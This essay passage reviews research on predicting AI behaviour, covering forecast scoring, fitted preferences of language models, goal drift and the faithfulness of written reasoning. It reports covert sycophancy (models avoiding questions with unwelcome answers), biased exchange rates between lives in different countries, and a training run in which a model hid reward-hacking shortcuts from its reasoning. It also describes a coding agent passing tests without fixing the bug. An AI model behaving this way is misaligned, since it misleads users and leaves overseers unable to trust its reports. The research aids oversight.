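Suppose a forecaster gives a robot an 80% chance of succeeding at each of ten errands, and it succeeds at eight. Each success adds a penalty of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is the average, (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Forecasting 100% every time would score 0.20, as would forecasting 60%. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25 however many errands succeeded.

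By this measure, a simulator can rank policies well and still forecast poorly. If it predicted a 40% chance of success on errands that the robot completes 70% of the time, its expected score would be 0.30, worse than always predicting 50%.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post by Chan for the research organisation GovAI, applies the same idea to people by proposing to test how well developers can predict their own models. In Chan's example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator prepares new tests and describes them in detail, but prevents the developer from running them. The developer predicts whether the model will pass each one, and the regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. A developer who does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how the model's behaviour carries over to new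 situations, and the regulator might ask for more testing or block the release.

Chan's example uses yes-or-no answers and treats 50% as chance, but if a model passes 90% of the tests, a developer could score 90% by saying "yes" every time. Chan also suggests a better comparison, with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size. Asking developers for probabilities and grading them with the Brier score would also show whether they know which of their predictions are unreliable.

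Underestimating a dangerous ability could do more harm than overestimating it, but if the regulator punished only underestimates, developers would learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan doubts that predicting test results is always worthwhile. A developer who is unsure how a model will behave could run more tests instead, and if those all went well, it might not matter that some results were surprising. It may also be that nobody can predict these results, in which case comparing developers on their predictions would be pointless. But more tests can't cover everything users will ask of a model, so someone eventually has to extrapolate.

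### Shifts of a new kind

All these forecasts extrapolate from recorded cases, so they may fail when a new case differs in a way that the recorded cases never varied. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but says it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Held-out tests help only with the kinds of change that researchers thought to hold out. Zhou and colleagues' new benchmarks, for example, were still sets of written questions that GPT-4o could rate on the same 18 scales. Bellot and colleagues' proofs imply that past behaviour alone can't rule anything out when the kind of change is completely unknown.

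A forecaster's good record does not reveal this problem. Suppose a forecaster has seen 10,000 errands with blue cups and correctly gives the robot a 95% chance of success. Its Brier score is about 0.05, which is excellent. It then predicts 95% for an owner with white cups, but the robot brings the blue jug, and the score for that errand is 0.90. If every owner in the area has white cups, the forecaster will be wrong about all of them at once.

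## What language-model agents choose and say about their goals

Before sending the robot to owners with white cups, its developers could ask it what it is trying to fetch. Many generalist agents now run on language models, so they can answer such questions, choose between outcomes described in words, and write out their reasoning before they act. This evidence is easy to collect, but it helps predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent's answers in a test match what it does elsewhere.

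### Fitting values to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

A language model may choose x on eight occasions and y on two. The Thurstonian model allows for this by giving each outcome a noisy value. The value of outcome o follows a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher value on that occasion:

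P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose x has a mean 1 higher than y. If both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses x 84% of the time. If both are 2, it does so only 69% of the time. The Boltzmann-rational model of the maze agents works in a similar way, but it can't represent some outcomes as having a less settled value than others.

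Mazeika and colleagues fitted these values to some choices and used them to predict others. The more capable the language model, the more accurate the predictions were. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. The largest models also named the option with their highest fitted value more than 60% of the time when asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The researchers conclude that language models develop value systems as they get larger.

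Some of the fitted values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for the value of saving N lives in country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

If countries X and Y have the same a, one life in Y is worth e^((b_Y − b_X)/a) lives in X. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The exchange rate grows exponentially with the difference between the fitted b values, so a gap of only 2.3a produces a tenfold rate, and small errors in b can become large errors in the rate.

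### When the model may decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the country comparison with GPT-4o. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale had five points and a neutral midpoint.

They also changed survey questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as listing the answers in reverse order or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. Across five language models, these changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people.

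Mazeika and colleagues had reported more stability. Their fitted values stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long extracts of software code. In close cases, however, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome had that label. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted values then predict other choices better.

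Indifference of this kind can't explain the exchange rates, because a model that was indifferent between countries would trade lives between them one for one. GPT-4o seems to favour some countries when it has to choose. Its neutral answers could be a trained reply that hides this preference, or the preference could arise only because the question forces a choice. Either way, the neutral answers better predict what it will do when it can decline to choose, and the forced choices what it will do when it can't.

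### The same choice during a different job

Giving a model a different job is a bigger change than rewording a question, and it can change what the model chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices, both when asked directly and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as life expectancy and "better vibes". The choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons, each between two jobs.

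Every model leaned further towards the Global South than its own average when writing a video script, and further towards the Global North when answering the bare question. Most preference surveys use bare questions, so they measure each model's preferences near one end of their range.

In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same when the job changed, but the order within a category often changed. Exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. In the formula above, a change of about 0.9a in the gap between two outcomes would be enough to change an exchange rate by that much.

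These results don't show that models have no preferences of their own, since someone who picks livelier countries for a video script may only be thinking of the audience. But to predict a model's choices, an observer needs to know the job as well as the fitted values, just as predicting the mouse's route to the cheese required knowing the layout of the maze. Knowing the job may matter more for predicting more capable models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to it and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least.

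An agent that books a trip also has to judge what its user wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. This inconsistency makes the agent's bookings harder to predict, though it is not evidence about the models' own preferences.

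### A better offer should win more often

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is a new case. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each. Three had less of whatever made the outcome worth choosing, and three had more. They then offered models a choice between each version and each of 30 other outcomes. If a model's values are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same rival:

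p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_7,

where p_1 is the win rate of the worst version and p_7 that of the best.

When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences stayed in order.

That figure exaggerates the disorder, because each sequence has six steps and a single reversal makes it fail. If reversals were independent, a reversal at about 8% of steps would produce that figure. The test can also be too easy to pass. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its win rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, but its average win rates hardly changed from one version to the next, so it may have passed partly by ignoring the improvements.

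| Model | Sequences in order, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did better than the largest, which conflicts with the claim that coherence rises with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more than size. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a great deal, but it made little difference to two other models, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

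The models generally responded to the variations. Forecasts based on a version's place in the sequence had an average AUROC of 0.92 on held-out choices, compared with 0.66 when the researchers shuffled the places. An observer can therefore expect the models to choose a much better offer more often, but can't count on this for a slightly better one.

### Choosing a task and then having to do it

A model that picks an option in a multiple-choice question doesn't have to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a batch of items and a batch twice as large. Some batches were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same length of output, models chose the smaller batch more often when the work was tedious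 than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker probably wouldn't want to hear, and would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user, so someone who read only its answers would miss it.

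The models most strongly preferred questions that invited the kind of writing models produce when they can write whatever they like. They chose these over questions from real people, taken from the website Quora, almost every time. Some of this preference may be for the wording, because a language model had helped to write the preferred questions and the models also preferred well-written questions.

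When choosing between questions, more capable models were less likely to make circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), which supports Mazeika and colleagues. The evidence was weaker for a set of professional tasks. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the option in the first or second position, the correlation between capability and circular choices was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

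The researchers also gave the models free time. When the models could only write, they produced very similar essays, and the researchers' software labelled 84% of them "contemplative". When the models had a computer and web access, their activities differed in ways nobody could have predicted from the essays. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

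People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models, and the fitted values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the pieces without seeing the promise. The researchers tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

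| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the piece written after the change |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Pleas for effort did improve the work, so the models were capable of better. Harmful causes made the work worse, so the sponsor's cause also affected the models somewhat. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so that drop may be a trained reaction.

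The experiments didn't include the strongest models available, and a preference might motivate a model in other kinds of task. On this evidence, though, values fitted to a model's choices predict further choices of the same kind very well but barely predict its effort.

### Using abilities fully and keeping to a goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. A model that writes better when urged to try harder, for example, wasn't using its full ability before, which counts as a lack of goal-directedness. To avoid mistaking a lack of ability for this kind of shortfall, the paper compares the model's performance with what its abilities should allow.

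Suppose separate tests show that a robot recognises a cup 90% of the time and opens a cupboard 90% of the time. If nothing else can go wrong, it should complete an errand that needs both about 81% of the time. If it completes the errand only 54% of the time, it is achieving two-thirds of what its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues applied this idea to four main tasks and found that most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. However, combining several skills may itself be a skill, which tests of the separate skills would miss. A model that lacked it could then seem less goal-directed than it is.

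An agent pursuing a goal should also keep performing well when its environment changes in ways that don't affect the goal. When Arghal and colleagues altered GPT-OSS-20B's mazes without changing their difficulty, the model's performance held up. The model also coped with goals it had to reach on the way to another. Both results are what we would expect from an agent trying to reach the marked square, although a useless key could distract the model.

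An agent may start with the right goal and gradually drift from it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied agents that faced competing goals in their environment, or that had first pursued a different goal as a means to an end. They measured drift as a departure from a neutral baseline, which is necessary because an agent that performs badly from the start hasn't drifted.

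All the tested agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and under pressure, but some kept to their goal much better than others. Further experiments suggested that agents drift because they become more susceptible to matching patterns in their context as it grows. An agent that has spent hours on a means to an end might therefore continue with it after the reason for it has gone. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up on newer models, also treats pressure from the context as a threat to an agent's goals.

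Short tests can't rule out that an agent's behaviour will change over a longer run. A household robot that follows its owner's instructions for ten minutes may behave differently after a day of errands, even with the same weights and instructions, because its input now includes a record of its own actions.

### When written reasoning explains an action

Reading an agent's reasoning might reveal such a change of goal as it happens, but the reasoning explains an action only if the action depends on it. In Okcu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B's moves did depend on its reasoning, although the model had usually chosen a move before it wrote the decision down. There is less reason to expect this of SIMA 2, which learned from reasoning that another model wrote after the actions had been taken.

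Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles. When the models had to give a rationale first, their ratings changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions. If a company's hiring software normally gives ratings without reasons, an auditor who asks it for reasons may get an explanation of a different rating from the one the software would normally give.

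Training can teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the model's behaviour look much better than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

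An agent's written reasoning is a better guide to its behaviour when that reasoning mentions a shortcut than when it doesn't. If a coding agent writes that it will make a test pass without fixing the bug, and then does so, its reasoning probably explains what it did. If the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the agent may still have taken one, and how likely that is depends on how its developers trained it.

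### What belief and desire require

Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence could ever show that a language model believes or wants something. Interpretationists think it could, because they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts and explains its behaviour well enough. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to language models.

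A rival view treats a language model as something like a library, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that this view can be right even though models produce new text, because new text can inherit its meaning from old text. They think the view has more trouble explaining cases in which a model seems to refer to something new, which a librarian, who has beliefs and intentions, can easily do.

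Other philosophers also require suitable states inside the system. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief apply to a model's internal representations, which the model must use in producing its output. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider several theories of what makes a state represent something. A state might represent cups because it carries information about them, because cups cause it, because its relations to other states mirror the relations between real things, or because it has the function of tracking cups. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from each theory.

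For an interpretationist, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices is direct evidence of preferences. The competition results make it harder to call those preferences desires, because a desire to save lives should lead to better work when lives depend on it. An interpretationist could reply that the ranking is a belief about which outcomes are better, much as a judge can rank essays without caring who wins. They could also explain the effects of changing the job by attributing narrower preferences, such as what a model favours when it writes video scripts. But the purpose of attributing preferences is to predict behaviour, and each qualification makes the attribution less useful in new situations.

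Anyone who thinks goals require internal representations needs evidence from inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the fitted value of an outcome from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted values did. Like other probe results, this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose. The researchers also retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The retraining didn't show which internal states produce the model's choices.

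Herrmann and Levinstein also expect a belief-like representation to work uniformly across topics. If preferences must meet a similar standard, Ajayi and colleagues' results are a problem, because with reasoning on, 89% of sequences about saving lives and species stayed in order but only 39% of those about personal freedom did.

Researchers could raise the value of one outcome by editing the activations that the probes read, and then repeat the forced choices and the writing competition. If the model chose that outcome more often and also wrote better when its work could bring the outcome about, interpretationists would have a pattern that predicts effort as well as choices, and their opponents would have an internal state that helps to cause both. If only the forced choices changed, the edited state would probably be part of how the model answers surveys.
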